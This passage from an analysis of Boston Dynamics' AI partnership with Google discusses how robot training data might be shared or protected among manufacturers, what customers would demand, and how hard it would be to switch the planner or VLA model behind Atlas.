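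The partners could prevent this by keeping a separate copy of the model for Atlas and training only that copy on Hyundai's data. But robots can learn from each other's recordings, as Apollo did in Google's 2025 tests, so if every manufacturer insisted on a separate copy, each would protect its own data but lose the benefit of everyone else's.

Contracts can protect trade secrets, but no data agreement can fully keep the general lessons engineers learn within one project. For example, a DeepMind researcher who discovers on Atlas that a certain camera angle causes failures will remember it when working on Apollo 2.

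Outside customers that buy Atlas would be letting a Hyundai subsidiary's robot record their production lines, which is a problem for other carmakers because they compete with Hyundai. GlobalFoundries doesn't compete with Hyundai, but it has chip-making methods to protect. To sell widely, Boston Dynamics will probably have to promise customers that their recordings won't reach Hyundai's car business, and perhaps that they won't reach Google either.

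### Could Boston Dynamics change its model supplier?

Even if the partnership is not fully exclusive, the contract could contain a minimum term, a fee for leaving or a ban on using certain rivals' models. The technical obstacles to leaving are easier to judge than the contractual ones.

The planner would be fairly easy to replace, because it communicates with the VLA in ordinary sentences. Engineers would mainly have to rewrite some instructions and check how well the new planner detects failures.

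Replacing the VLA would take much longer. Boston Dynamics could train another model on its teleoperation recordings, provided it owns them, but each factory task would need new tests. For illustration, if validating a task took two weeks and ten teams worked in parallel, 300 tasks would take 60 weeks. Switching before 2028 would take much less time than switching after Atlas has taken over hundreds of jobs.

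Boston Dynamics can reduce this dependence by keeping the motion controller, as Playter said it would, and by securing the right to reuse the recordings. It still has its own AI researchers. But it would lose any trained Gemini model that Google owns, along with what that model had learned from other robots.

Google could also end the partnership or give Atlas less attention. It already works with Apptronik, so it doesn't rely on Boston Dynamics alone for humanoids. Hyundai's best protection is the number of factory jobs it can offer robots, which should keep Google interested as long as Hyundai goes ahead with its plan to use tens of thousands of them.
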